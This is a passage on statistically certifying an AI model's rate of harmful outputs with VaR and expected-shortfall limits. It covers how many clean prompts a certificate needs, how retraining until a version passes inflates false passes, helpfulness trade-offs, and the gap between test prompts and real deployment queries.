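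A VaR certificate at a stricter level also limits ES. With the 29,956 clean prompts in the earlier table, the developer can certify that VaR at 0.9999 is at most *x*, so ES at 0.999 is at most *x* + 0.1(1−*x*). The developer can publish the VaR limit, which is easy to explain, and derive the ES limit from it.

This arrangement stops working if the developer retrains after every failed test until a version passes. VaR then becomes the target again, even if every test uses new prompts. Twelve attempts with models just over the limit give the same 46% chance of a false pass as choosing among 12 checkpoints. The developer should fix the number of attempts in advance, divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among them, and reject any new version with a higher ES than the last.

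Training on ES can also make the VaR limit harder to meet. When Snell and colleagues chose settings for a system that recognises emotions in Reddit comments, choosing by ES instead of VaR improved the guaranteed ES from 0.63 to 0.57 but worsened the guaranteed VaR from 0.23 to 0.31. A developer close to the limit may have to give up some helpfulness to meet it.

Finally, the certificate covers only the mix of prompts in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the two. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from two well-known benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. If the developer can argue that no type of prompt will be more than five times as common in use as in the test, the level correction requires a certificate at 0.9998 instead of 0.999, which takes 14,978 clean prompts.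 The guarantee does not cover types of prompt missing from the test.
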